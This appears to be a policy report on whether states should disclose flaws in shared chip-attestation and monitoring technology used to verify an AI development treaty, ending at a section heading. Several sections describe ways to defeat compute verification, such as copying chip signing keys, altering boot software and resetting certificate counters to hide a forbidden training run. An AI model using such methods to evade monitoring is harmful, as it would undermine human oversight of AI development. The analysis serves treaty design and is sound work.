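# Disclosing flaws in shared AI verification technology: the duties and incentives of states

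## What a flaw in shared verification technology is and what its finder can do

Shared verification technology is hardware, software or cryptography that several parties to an agreement rely on to check one another's compliance. Governments that agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence would probably need it, because the activity they were limiting happens inside computer chips, where a visiting inspector cannot see it. Like any complicated technology, it would contain flaws. A state, a company or a single person might find one. Honest parties would want to know about the flaw, and a party that wanted to cheat would pay for the information. An agreement could require finders to tell every party at once, or let each state weigh disclosure against secrecy. It could also require finders to report to a neutral body that releases the information in stages, or offer finders who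 come forward a reward and forgiveness for what they did before.

The problem is still hypothetical because, as far as public reports show, no AI agreement in force in early December 2026 relies on shared verification technology. The United States and China have come closest to a relevant agreement, with two understandings. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way to check this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would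 work. Verification is still at the research stage. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, found that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### What an agreement would limit and how parties would check it

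Most proposals start from computing power, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Parties would gather every cluster larger than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. There they would accept inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms built into the chips, and reruns of declared work to check that it gives the declared result. A flaw in these methods could force a shutdown, because the parties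 would have to switch the chips off, and prove that they stay off, if the body in charge of verification concluded that its methods no longer gave enough assurance.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, asked how such checks would fit together. An inspected state has to establish four things: that it really did the computing it declared, that this work met the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else of any size, and that it has no hidden ones. The paper sets out six layers of verification that could each, if fully built, support all four claims:

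- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power draw
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

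The chip layer relies on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the device signs a measurement of the running software with a key that nobody can extract, so a remote party can check what is running on which machine without trusting the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the H100 as the most relevant existing chip for this purpose because its protected area is on the AI chip itself.

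### A data centre that reports through attested chips

Suppose state A runs a data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips and has promised state B that no training run there will exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues outline how A's chips could report the computations they run, and a flaw could enter at almost every stage of that process.

The manufacturer places a private key in each chip at the factory. The chip's owner should not be able to read or overwrite this key. B holds the matching public key, which it uses to recognise the chip's signature. Anyone who copies the private keys, at the factory or by probing a finished chip, can sign reports on any computer.

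When the chip starts, its secure boot feature loads only system software with an approved signature. The chip computes and signs a fingerprint of that software, and B compares this fingerprint with the one both states agreed on. A flaw in the boot code could let A load altered software while the chip still reported the approved fingerprint.

A's engineers then load a job and declare whether it is training and which parts of memory will hold the model and the data. The system software checks the declaration against what the chips do and signs a certificate for the run, the cryptographic record that B will examine. A flaw at this stage would be a way to evade the check. Baker and colleagues warn that A could encode a forbidden model inside output that looks harmless, or slip chips without the approved software into the cluster, where they could exchange data that nobody logs.

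The system must also prevent A from discarding certificates. Each chip could count the certificates it signs, using a counter that can only go up. B could also add up the chip-hours on all the certificates and compare the total with the hours that 10,000 chips could have worked. But if A can reset the counter and pad the hours on its other certificates, it can hide a whole run. B's checking program is also part of the shared technology, and a mistake in it, such as accepting a malformed signature, would make verification fail even if the chips had no flaws.

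The hidden run could be short. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, A's 10,000 chips would take about 28 hours, or 1.3 per cent of their available chip-hours over three months. Power meters might well miss such a small share. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they expect small uses to fall within the sensors' margins of error. A treaty with a threshold this low would therefore rely more on the chips' own reports, where the same paper finds the most severe security problems.

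### False passes, false alarms and leaks

Baker and colleagues judged each mechanism on criteria including its effectiveness, rate of false alarms and protection of confidential information. A flaw can damage any of these, and who benefits depends on which one it damages.

A false pass is a result that shows compliance where there is none. The copied key, the altered boot software and the vanished certificate all produce one. A false pass benefits a party that wants to break the agreement, at the expense of those that still observe its limits. The size of the benefit depends on the other layers of verification. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent layers each have a 70 per cent chance of catching a hidden run. The run then escapes all three with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. If a flaw disables one layer, the figure rises to 9 per cent, which may still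 be low enough to deter cheating. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If the chips, the network taps and B's analysis computers all use the same cryptographic library, one mistake in the library could compromise all three.

A false alarm occurs when the technology indicates cheating that never took place. B might welcome one if it wanted to discredit A, justify leaving the agreement, or temporarily stop A's data centre. Baker and colleagues list temporarily pausing the suspect computers as a possible response to ambiguous evidence, and under Scher and colleagues' draft, a loss of assurance would be enough to switch the chips off. False alarms can also help a cheater, because inspectors who have investigated many of them will be slower to believe a real one.

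A leak can do harm even when every verdict on compliance is correct. B's tests have to run on A's models, data and code, which are valuable commercially and perhaps militarily. These are meant to be kept safe by Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that runs an outsider's test on data inside a protected area and returns only the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that such areas are known to be vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from a chip's power use or timing. A leak benefits B, the inspecting state, and any thief who learns of it, and it harms A, the inspected state. A therefore has an immediate reason to report a leak it finds in its own data centre, while B has almost no reason to report one. Some flaws will belong to more than one kind. For example, an attacker who breaks into the protected area to read a model may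 also find the signing key there.

### Report, exploit or hoard

The finder of any such flaw can exploit it now, hoard it or report it. If A's intelligence service finds a way to produce false passes, for example, A can train beyond the limit and show B clean certificates, at the risk that a whistleblower or a foreign spy exposes the run. Hoarding the flaw means keeping it secret and unused so that A can exploit it later, perhaps if B pulls ahead or the agreement begins to fail. Hoarding breaks no limit on training and leaves little for an inspector to detect.

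Reporting a flaw has drawbacks even for a state that never meant to cheat. Under a rule like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, the report might shut down A's own data centres along with everyone else's. Repair may also be very expensive. New software can fix some flaws, but Baker and colleagues point out that hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. In their paper's example, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

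A company or a lone researcher faces the same choices and could also sell the flaw to a government. The law might discourage them from reporting it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that undermines verification, and on a broad reading this includes searching for flaws in attestation. Their draft asks each party to build secure channels for reporting restricted discoveries made by accident, but these would be less reassuring to a researcher who searched on purpose.

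The finder is in an awkward position because it depends on the technology too. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple monitoring devices, with designs open to everyone's inspection, since neither side would trust a device that only the other had examined. The chips already come from few sources. Scher and colleagues report that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips in them. So if A can fake a pass, B probably can as well. When A discovers the flaw, it gains a way to cheat but can no longer trust B's certificates, because it has no way of knowing whether B had already found the same flaw.

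A also cannot protect itself quietly, whereas a state that hoards a flaw in an ordinary operating system can repair its own computers and leave its rivals' open. If the flaw is a false pass, the machines A needs repaired are in B's data centres. If it is a leak, A could in principle patch its own chips, but the patch would change the software's fingerprint, and the next attestation would show B that A had altered something.

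This assumes that both sides use the same equipment, which may become less true. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of NVIDIA's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own chip industry. If A's data centres ran on American chips and B's on Chinese ones, A could keep a flaw in the American chips secret without having to doubt B's reports because of it. The two would be exposed to the same flaws only in what they still shared, such as the cryptography, the monitoring devices outside the chips, or a data centre that both sides have checked, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes for running tests that preserve privacy.

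### Coordinated disclosure and why it fits badly

In computer security, people who find flaws customarily follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder first tells those who can repair the flaw, usually the company that makes the product, and later tells the public, on a timetable agreed with the maker. Between the two disclosures there is an embargo, when everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it confidential while the maker prepares a repair. If the flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinating organisation may involve them all. Secrecy keeps criminals from learning of the flaw before users can protect themselves, and the publication date puts pressure on a maker that would rather delay. The procedure is based on the assumptions that the maker wants a sound product and that the people inside the embargo mean users no harm.

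Both assumptions are doubtful between rival states. The parties to an AI agreement would be competitors who signed it partly because they distrust one another, and those who hear of a flaw may exploit it. If A tells B about a false pass, B has a working method of cheating until the flaw is repaired. If A tells only the manufacturer, the risk depends on which government has influence over that company. NVIDIA, for example, is American, and Baker and colleagues note that the manufacturer usually decides which system software a chip will accept. A government with influence over the manufacturer could read each report first, slow the repair, or hide a new weakness in it. They suggest that the parties could revoke the manufacturer's key and give this authority to the verifier, though somebody would still have to guard the new key.

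An embargo that waited for new chips could last for years, and every state inside it would know how to cheat during that time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that if cryptography built into a chip's hardware fails, the owner cannot swap in a new method and has to replace the chip. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of two to five years to develop security features good enough for remote monitoring, then perhaps four more to produce new chips with them, though they hope that retrofitting old chips would take only one or two years.

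## The case for a duty to tell every party at once

An agreement could have no embargo and instead require anyone who finds a flaw in the shared verification technology to tell every party at the same time, whether or not a repair exists.

The argument for such a duty starts with B's reliance on the technology. B holds back its own AI development on the understanding that A does too, and it uses the technology to confirm this. If A learns that the technology can produce a false pass and keeps quiet, B goes on accepting certificates that A knows to be unreliable. Even if A observes every limit on training, its silence defeats the purpose of the verification and leaves B exposed to any third state that has found the same flaw.

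Telling everyone about a flaw, rather than only the manufacturer or a few trusted governments, can also make it less useful to exploit. A forged certificate is useful only while somebody believes it. Once all parties know how to forge a certain kind of certificate, they can stop accepting it and fall back on inspectors, cameras and reruns of declared work. A false alarm also loses most of its force when everyone knows how to trigger it. Leaks are different because B can use a leak to copy A's models no matter who else knows about it, so immediate disclosure would probably do A more harm than good until a patch was ready.

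The fallback has to begin quickly, because each recipient also learns from the notice how to cheat. A data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips could finish a forbidden run in little more than a day, and one with 100,000 could do it in under three hours. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest siting declared data centres where inspectors can reach them from an international airport within 12 hours. Inspectors could then arrive before the smaller data centre finished its run, but hours after the larger one had. A duty to tell everyone at once therefore works best where inspectors are already on site, as Scher and colleagues expect in the early years, or where operators must pause the affected chips as soon as a notice arrives.

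### What existing law requires

Part of this duty may already exist. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) obliges the parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith. The article restates a principle older than the convention, so the principle also binds states outside it.

What good faith would require of a finder depends on what the finder does. If A uses a flaw to hide a forbidden training run, it breaks the limit on training, and B need not argue about good faith. If A sends B certificates that it knows to be worthless, it is only pretending to keep its promise to accept verification, which is hard to square with Article 26. But if A has merely noticed a flaw and its own certificates are honest, good faith may not require it to report the flaw, because good faith governs how a state carries out its promises and A never promised to report flaws. B could reply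 that verification has no purpose if the parties keep quiet when it fails. A tribunal might accept that, but a state is unlikely to give up a valuable secret because of a contested reading of good faith.

An express clause would remove the doubt, and Article 26 would make the clause binding. Article 27 bars a party from using its own law to justify a failure to perform a treaty, so A could not plead that its secrecy laws prevented it from reporting.

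International law also contains a duty to warn others of a known danger. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The Court based the duty to warn on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights.

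The judgment bound only Britain and Albania, though the Court described the principles behind it as general and well recognised. They fit a flaw in verification technology imperfectly, partly because a faulty certificate does not directly cause physical damage. A state's obligation over the use of its territory would apply if a company in A used the flaw to hide a forbidden run and A's government knew, but the government could meet it by stopping the run without revealing the flaw. The obligation would hardly apply to a flaw in B's data centres, which A does not control. The case supports the idea that silence can be unlawful, but gives little basis for a general duty to disclose flaws.

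Under a nonbinding United Nations norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. It is one of 11 norms for states' use of information technology that a group of government experts recommended in 2015. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the norms as voluntary. Member states later agreed by consensus in the General Assembly to be guided by the experts' report (United Nations, 2021).

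A later group of United Nations experts expanded on this norm in 2021. They stressed quick repair, suggested legal protection for researchers, and proposed that states disclose flaws through existing international bodies, but they set no deadline. They also said disclosure procedures should be consistent with domestic legislation, and they did not specify what a state's own agencies must do with the flaws they find. A government that keeps some flaws for its intelligence services could therefore claim to follow the norm. Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report* explains that none of the 11 norms, including this one, alters anything that is binding. The norm covers the chips and software used for verification, as it covers all information technology, but B cannot enforce it.

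### How other reporting duties work

In other fields, states and companies already have binding duties to report dangerous events. Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states that accept its safeguards do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and those states must send it special reports when something goes wrong.

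The newest example is Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which took effect on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) explains what manufacturers must report and to whom. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu give the deadlines.

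| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | The state responsible for the facility or activity | A release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | "Forthwith", with further details "promptly" | States that are or may be affected, and the IAEA, which informs the others |
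| IAEA special reports | The state under safeguards | A possible loss of nuclear material above a set limit, or an unexpected change in containment that makes unauthorised removal possible | Without delay | The IAEA |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | The manufacturer | An actively exploited flaw in its product, or a severe security incident, of which it becomes aware | For a flaw: early warning in 24 hours, main notification in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

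The IAEA's rule on containment is the closest model for an AI agreement. It requires a state to report as soon as a change makes it possible to remove nuclear material without permission, even if nobody has removed any. A flaw that allows false passes is the same kind of event. The European rule is triggered only by active exploitation, so it would not cover a state that keeps a flaw secret without using it. Even after exploitation, it would not require an intelligence service that found the flaw to report it.

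Under the 1986 convention, the warning goes to the states in danger, as B would want. But neighbouring states can measure radiation that crosses their borders, so a government that hides a serious accident will probably be caught. An AI agreement would lack this advantage, because a flaw gives no such signal. Hearing about an accident also doesn't help a neighbour cause another.

These duties often place a government between the person who notices the problem and the other states. The US nuclear regulator's rule, the NRC's *§ 75.36 Special reports*, requires operators under IAEA safeguards to telephone the regulator immediately about unexpected changes in containment. The state must send the special report to the IAEA separately. European manufacturers file through one online system, as ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes, but according to the European Commission, the national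 response team may delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries in exceptional circumstances, on justified cybersecurity grounds.

A delay between one government learning of a flaw and the others learning of it is a small risk among allies. Between rivals, it would let one government read about a flaw that one of its own companies had found, and use it, before its rival heard anything. The parties could prevent this by having companies and researchers file their reports on a platform that every party can read at the same time. It is unclear whether governments would accept that, because each would have to order its own companies to send sensitive technical information straight to a rival.

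### The missing clause in a draft AI treaty

Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. None of the treaty's 15 articles obliges a party to report a flaw in verification technology.

Several clauses in the draft treaty come close to requiring parties to disclose flaws. A party that discovers a training run above the limits must report it to the treaty's technical body, but it need not report a way to hide such a run. The rule that shuts chips down when assurance fails does not require anyone to tell the technical body about the flaw that would trigger it. People who discover flaws by accident can report them to the technical body through secure channels, but the draft does not require them to.

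The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A report to the technical body would therefore reach both of the main rivals, but the draft does not require anyone to make one. A clause could read: "A party that has reason to believe that a flaw in shared verification technology could produce a false pass, a false alarm or a leak shall notify every other party within 24 hours, whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw."

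### Choices in drafting the duty

An AI agreement would need to define "reason to believe". Engineers who test complicated technology see many oddities, and most are harmless. If every oddity counted, a state could hide one serious flaw among hundreds of trivial reports. If only a working attack counted, A's engineers could stop one step short of building it and say that they never knew. The IAEA sets a low bar by requiring a state to report once circumstances lead it to believe that a loss may have occurred. The AI agreement could start the reporting period when a competent engineer thinks the flaw is more likely real than not, or two weeks after somebody first records the problem, whichever comes first. The two-week limit would remove the benefit of deliberately not investigating further.

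The parties would also have to agree whose knowledge counts as the state's. A duty that covered only what the foreign ministry knew would achieve little, because the people most likely to search for flaws work in intelligence services and military cyber units. The clause would have to cover them and their contractors. Otherwise A could pay a company to find flaws and store them until A wanted one. A cannot report what private finders with no link to the government have not told it, but it could promise to pass a law that makes them report, as the United States does with nuclear operators.

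Article 5 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* is a useful template for the content of a flaw report. It requires the notifying state to provide details such as the time, cause and expected course of the accident, as far as it has them, and to add to them later. A first notice about a flaw could give the affected devices and software versions, the kind of harm, any use the finder has made of the flaw, and what the other parties can do in the meantime.

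Whether the notice should also explain the method of attack is a harder question. B needs some proof that the flaw is real, because A might invent one to shut down B's data centres, but a party that wants to cheat could use the method. For some flaws, A could prove its claim without revealing the method. If A has found a way to copy a chip's private key, for example, B can choose a random message and ask A to sign it with that key. Only someone who controls the key could do this, and B learns nothing about how A got it. The strict version of the duty would still require A to reveal the method, whereas advocates of staged disclosure would let A withhold it for a time.

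The right deadline depends on how fast the danger develops. In the Corfu case, an Albanian lookout reported the British ships at about 13:00, and the first mine exploded shortly before 15:00. The International Court of Justice accepted that a general notice to all shipping might have been impossible if the mines had been laid only the night before, but it still found that almost two hours was enough time to warn the ships themselves. Even 24 hours is long in an AI agreement, because 10,000 chips could complete about 86 per cent of a forbidden run in that time. But a much shorter deadline would produce many mistaken reports. A brief early warning within a day, as in the European law, seems a reasonable compromise if the agreement treats any use of the flaw before the report as a breach in itself.

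No wording of the duty would settle every problem. A state that learned of a flaw by spying on another party would have to expose its source to report it, which is one of the things an equities process would weigh. A state might also stop looking for flaws so that it never had any to report.

### Can anyone prove what a state knew?

The obvious objection to the duty is that nobody could enforce it. If state A keeps a flaw secret and state B later discovers it, A can claim not to have known. The duty would then constrain only honest states, many of which would have reported the flaw anyway.

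Albania, too, denied knowing about the mines. The International Court of Justice refused to presume that it knew merely because they lay in its waters. But Britain had no way to gather evidence inside Albania, so the Court allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Several facts suggested that Albania knew. It had watched the strait closely and had fired in the direction of British cruisers that May. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. On a moonless night, the Court's experts tested whether they could detect a small ship with no lights from a lookout post. They heard its motor at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at 570 metres. Albania had also protested about the British navy's presence in its waters without complaining about the minefield.

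There might be similar evidence that A knew about a flaw. A might have altered its own equipment shortly before the flaw became public, or asked for extra inspectors in B's data centres without giving a reason. Investigators might find that one of A's older hacking tools exploited the flaw. But a state that hoarded flaws carefully would leave none of these traces. Minelayers have to work for hours in view of the coast, whereas an engineer can find a flaw in private and record it in a single file. The United Nations experts of 2021 also wrote that states should substantiate any accusation that another state has committed wrongful acts. Proof good enough for a court would probably appear only after somebody had used the flaw or talked about it.

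The Corfu judgment also helps B. Under it, a state asked for an explanation cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and it may have to describe the inquiries it made. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give A 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. B could ask which of A's agencies had examined a component and what they had recorded. A could lie, but more officials would then know about the lie.

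### Whistleblowers

Those officials are the most promising source of proof. Suppose 30 people in A's government know about a hoarded flaw and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 26 per cent in one year (1 − 0.99³⁰) and about 60 per cent over three years. With only five people, the figures fall to about 5 and 14 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, and it surely differs between countries. A careful state would keep the group small, but this would make the flaw harder to use, because hiding a large training run also takes data centre staff.

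The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors and public officials who come forward, along with their families. Parties could not dismiss or prosecute them, confidentiality agreements would not bind them, and other parties would offer them asylum. But this protection covers people who reveal violations of the agreement or activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Without a duty to report flaws, hoarding them is not clearly a violation, and an official who exposed it might have no protection. With a duty, insiders would know that the secrecy is unlawful and would be protected if they revealed it. This may be the best practical argument for a duty that B could rarely enforce by itself.

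Asylum does little for someone who cannot leave the country, and a rival's intelligence service could invent a whistleblower or pay one to lie. The draft's follow-up procedure is also weak against the strongest states. Inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Inspectors who did get in would be looking for a document, which is much easier to hide than a data centre. A whistleblower would therefore need to bring dated records. A working demonstration of the flaw would show that it was real, but not that A had known about it.

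### Joint testing with shared logs

The parties could also try to learn of flaws together. Engineers from A and B would test the same devices in a shared laboratory, which would log who ran each test, on which version of the software, with what input and what result. Each log entry would include a fingerprint of the one before it, so that nobody could delete or alter an old entry without creating a mismatch, and every party would keep a copy. If a flaw was discovered two years later, the parties could search the log to see whether A's team had ever triggered it.

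Flaws that appeared in the joint laboratory would need no further disclosure, because every party would already have the record. But an engineer from A might notice during a joint session that a device responds strangely to a malformed signature, move on without comment, and investigate later in one of A's own laboratories. The log would contain only one odd result among many thousands. The parties could ban private testing, but they could not enforce the ban while the designs were open to everyone. Intelligence services would also be reluctant to share logs that reveal how each side looks for flaws.

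### Planted flaws

A bolder idea is to plant flaws in the technology and see who reports them. The technical body would put, say, 20 flaws into the software of some monitoring devices. Before handing the devices over, it would describe each flaw in a document and give every party a fingerprint computed from that document. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Each party would then examine the devices for six months and submit a sealed report. The technical body would open all the reports on the same day so that the first one would not tip off the other parties. It would then publish its document, and the parties would check it against the fingerprint. Without this check, a state that had hidden a real weakness in the devices might claim that it was one of the planted flaws.

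A party that fails to report a planted flaw may have missed it, but the parties can still learn something by comparing its reports of planted flaws with its reports of genuine flaws in the same devices. Suppose A reports 14 of the 20 planted flaws, which suggests that its engineers find about 70 per cent of flaws. Over the same six months the other parties report ten genuine flaws. A should have found about seven of these, but it reports only one. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the probability of such a low count by chance is about 1 in 7,000. The other parties could reasonably suspect that A had recognised the planted flaws, reported those, and kept genuine ones to itself.

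The inference depends heavily on the assumption that genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find, and A's engineers catch only 20 per cent of them, the engineers would report one or none of the ten about 38 per cent of the time even if they reported every flaw they found. Such a result would not show that A was withholding flaws. The technical body would have to plant flaws that look like genuine ones and are as hard to find, without knowing what the undiscovered ones look like. Experienced engineers might also spot a planted flaw because somebody had recently changed that part of the code for no good reason.

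Planting flaws is also dangerous, because the staff who write them know how to defeat the devices and could sell that information. The technical body could reduce this risk by planting flaws only in test devices whose results nobody relies on, but the parties would soon learn which devices those were and behave well with them. The parties would also have to consent in advance, partly because the United Nations experts want states to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions in technology products.

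The method would be least useful for the chips themselves. Software on a monitoring device is easy to change, but planting a flaw in a chip's circuits would require altering the design and manufacturing a special batch. A state that understood this could report everything it found in the monitoring devices, earn a reputation for honesty, and hoard only the flaws it found in the chips.

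## The case for letting states weigh secrecy against disclosure

Intelligence officials often argue that a government should keep some of the flaws it finds secret. Under an AI agreement, this approach would let each state decide, flaw by flaw, whether to tell the other parties. The United States and Britain already make such decisions about ordinary software through an equities process, a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence or military use.

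### Why a state might keep a flaw

Reporting a flaw can help a state that is cheating. Suppose state B exploits a leak in the chips of state A's data centre and sees that A is hiding a training run. If B reports the leak, A will patch it and B will no longer be able to see the run. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, had a similar concern about ordinary software. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017), he wrote of keeping some flaws to use against very capable adversaries who might otherwise go unnoticed, and he considered weighing the risks a vital duty of government.

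Disclosure can also expose a source. If only five people in A's government know about the flaw and one of them told B, a report from B would let A narrow its search for the spy to those five.

States might also refuse to sign a treaty that made them disclose everything they knew, or sign it and hide their work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives a related reason for keeping its own process. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes the centre as calling it naïve to disclose everything. If the centre were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence services would still look for flaws, but the centre's staff would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened next. An absolute duty to disclose could have the same effect in any government, because intelligence officers would stop telling the colleagues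 most likely to argue for disclosure.

The threat of refusal is hard to assess because any state negotiating a treaty has reason to exaggerate what it would be giving up. A duty limited to shared verification technology would still let spies keep secret the flaws they find in a rival's phones and ministry computers. But some of this technology also has ordinary commercial uses. Heartbleed, for example, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that websites use to encrypt traffic, and the library's developers missed it from 2012 to 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts that Bloomberg accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of knowing about Heartbleed and exploiting it, which the government denied. If the parties' monitoring devices used such a library, a duty to report its flaws could deprive an intelligence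 service of access to many other targets. States would have less to lose if the parties built the devices from components with no other use.

### How the United States decides

The US government created its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and published a revised charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. Under the charter, agencies should prioritize the public's interest in cybersecurity and disclose the flaws they discover, unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter covers only flaws that are new and not publicly known, and it put the National Security Council in charge.

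Zero Day explains how a case moves through the process, drawing largely on the original charter of 2010:

1. The agency that finds a flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say whether either choice would affect their operations.
3. A review board considers the case. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command, and the departments of Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security. The finding agency can bring in experts to support its position, and if the members disagree, they vote.
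4. If the board chooses disclosure, the finding agency has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses secrecy, it reviews the decision every year.
5. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting a flaw it has kept, the board has one business day to decide again.

The board can also choose an option between secrecy and full disclosure. It can tell only selected organisations about the flaw, limit how agencies use it, or alert the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

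This timetable would be slow for an AI agreement. Even an undisputed case could take 13 working days, long enough for 10,000 H100-class chips to finish about 14 runs above the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The exemptions are a bigger problem. The board does not review flaws that an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement or receives from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies only have to tell the board's chair about these flaws and tell the other members how many there are. If an AI agreement had the same exemptions, A could avoid review by buying a false pass from a company that insisted on secrecy, or by getting one from an ally that had never signed the agreement.

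### What the published figures show

US officials have long said that they disclose most of the flaws they find. In 2015 the NSA said it disclosed more than 91 per cent. But a former White House official told reporters that the agency had probably used many of those flaws to gather intelligence before reporting them, according to Lincoln Daily News.

The latest published count, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, is 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were flaws the board was considering for the first time, and ten were flaws it had kept secret in earlier years. The office could not report how many of the 39 flaws vendors had since patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. It also gave no figure for the flaws the board decided to keep secret.

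The ten older flaws allow a rough estimate of the share of new flaws the board discloses when it first considers them. If the board releases ten old flaws in a typical year, it must also be keeping at least ten new ones a year, or it would eventually run out of old ones to release. It would then disclose at most 29 of every 39 new flaws, or about three-quarters, at first consideration. The officials' figure of more than 90 per cent may include flaws they disclosed years later, or 2023 may have been an unusual year, but nobody outside the government can tell which.

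Congress receives more information. A US statute, as published by GovInfo, requires a classified annual report on how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they disclosed, as well as notice of changes to the process. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 figures, told Zero Day that this was still too little. The public does not know, for instance, how often agencies that want to exploit a flaw outvote those that want it repaired. Agencies also failed to follow the process between 2010 and 2013, when only the NSA reviewed its flaws, using its own procedure.

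### Pressure from AI in 2026

As far as public reports show, the 2017 charter still applies, but the conditions it was written for have changed. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that people had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They attribute the increase to AI systems, which find flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The cryptographer Matthew Green expects this to hurt government hackers, according to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026). If technology companies use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, fewer will remain for agencies to exploit. This could make a state more willing to disclose a flaw that others will soon find anyway, or more protective of the few it has left. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel,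 both former White House officials, argue that the US process has to change.

In July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws from industry and coordinates repairs. Its announcement did not mention the equities process. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the president ordered the Treasury to consult the NSA's director, among others, in setting up the clearinghouse. Two weeks after the launch, the government had not explained what confidentiality protections would cover companies' reports. A company could not tell from any published rule whether an intelligence agency might use its report before a repair was ready.

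Townsend reports that in Britain, any flaw that outsiders report to the NCSC is exempt from the equities process, and the centre will disclose it. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule, so that no government could keep secret a flaw that a company or researcher had reported in good faith.

### The British process

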